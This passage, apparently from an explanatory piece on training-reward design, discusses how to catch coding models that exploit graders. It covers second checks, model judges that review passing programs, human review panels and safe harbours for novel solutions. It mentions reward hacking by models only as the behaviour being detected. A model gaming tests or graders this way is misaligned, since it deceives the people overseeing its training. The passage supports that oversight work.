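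A second check can greatly increase the share of penalties that are correct. Suppose the designer applies one to the 575 flagged attempts, and it confirms 90% of the exploits and wrongly confirms 5% of the legitimate attempts. That leaves 72 exploits and about 25 legitimate attempts, so the share of correct penalties rises from 14% to about 74%. The share of all exploits caught falls only from 80% to 72%. The improvement will be smaller if both checks wrongly flag the same unfamiliar solutions.

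### Review before a penalty

A designer can also require a review before penalizing an attempt, as Britain does with its advisory panel.

The review can focus on flagged attempts that pass the tests. In the example with 575 flags, if 40% of the honest attempts and all of the exploits pass, 278 flagged attempts remain, including 80 exploits. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a model judge examined only passing programs for reward hacking, and programs confirmed as exploits received no reward. Other judges checked whether hidden tests depended on assumptions the task didn't support, and investigated tasks on which every attempt had failed. Reviewing failures matters for new solutions because a solution that the grader rejects never reaches the judge that checks for exploits.

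*TinyV* (2025) offers another way to design such an appeal. It studied correct mathematical answers that a rule-based verifier had rejected during training. Its remedy is a small model that rechecks only the rejected answers, so the designer can keep the original verifier.

Human panels are slower but can examine the task itself. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, another programming benchmark, in which an automated filter flagged 286 of 731 tasks as possibly broken. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task. They formed their own judgment from the description, the tests and the reference solution before reading the filter's analysis, and escalated disagreements for further review. The engineers found faults in 249 tasks, while a separate review by AI agents and a researcher found faults in 200. A panel judging a suspected exploit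 could use the same order, so that the accusation doesn't influence its first reading.

If each review took 15 minutes, one person would need about 70 hours to review the 278 passing attempts. The designer could send the panel only unfamiliar methods and have a model judge review the rest. While the panel decides, the designer can screen the attempt out of training, which avoids a wrongful penalty but also withholds reward from a good new method. If the panel clears the method, the designer can add it to the safe harbours, so the policy receives full credit the next time it finds that method.
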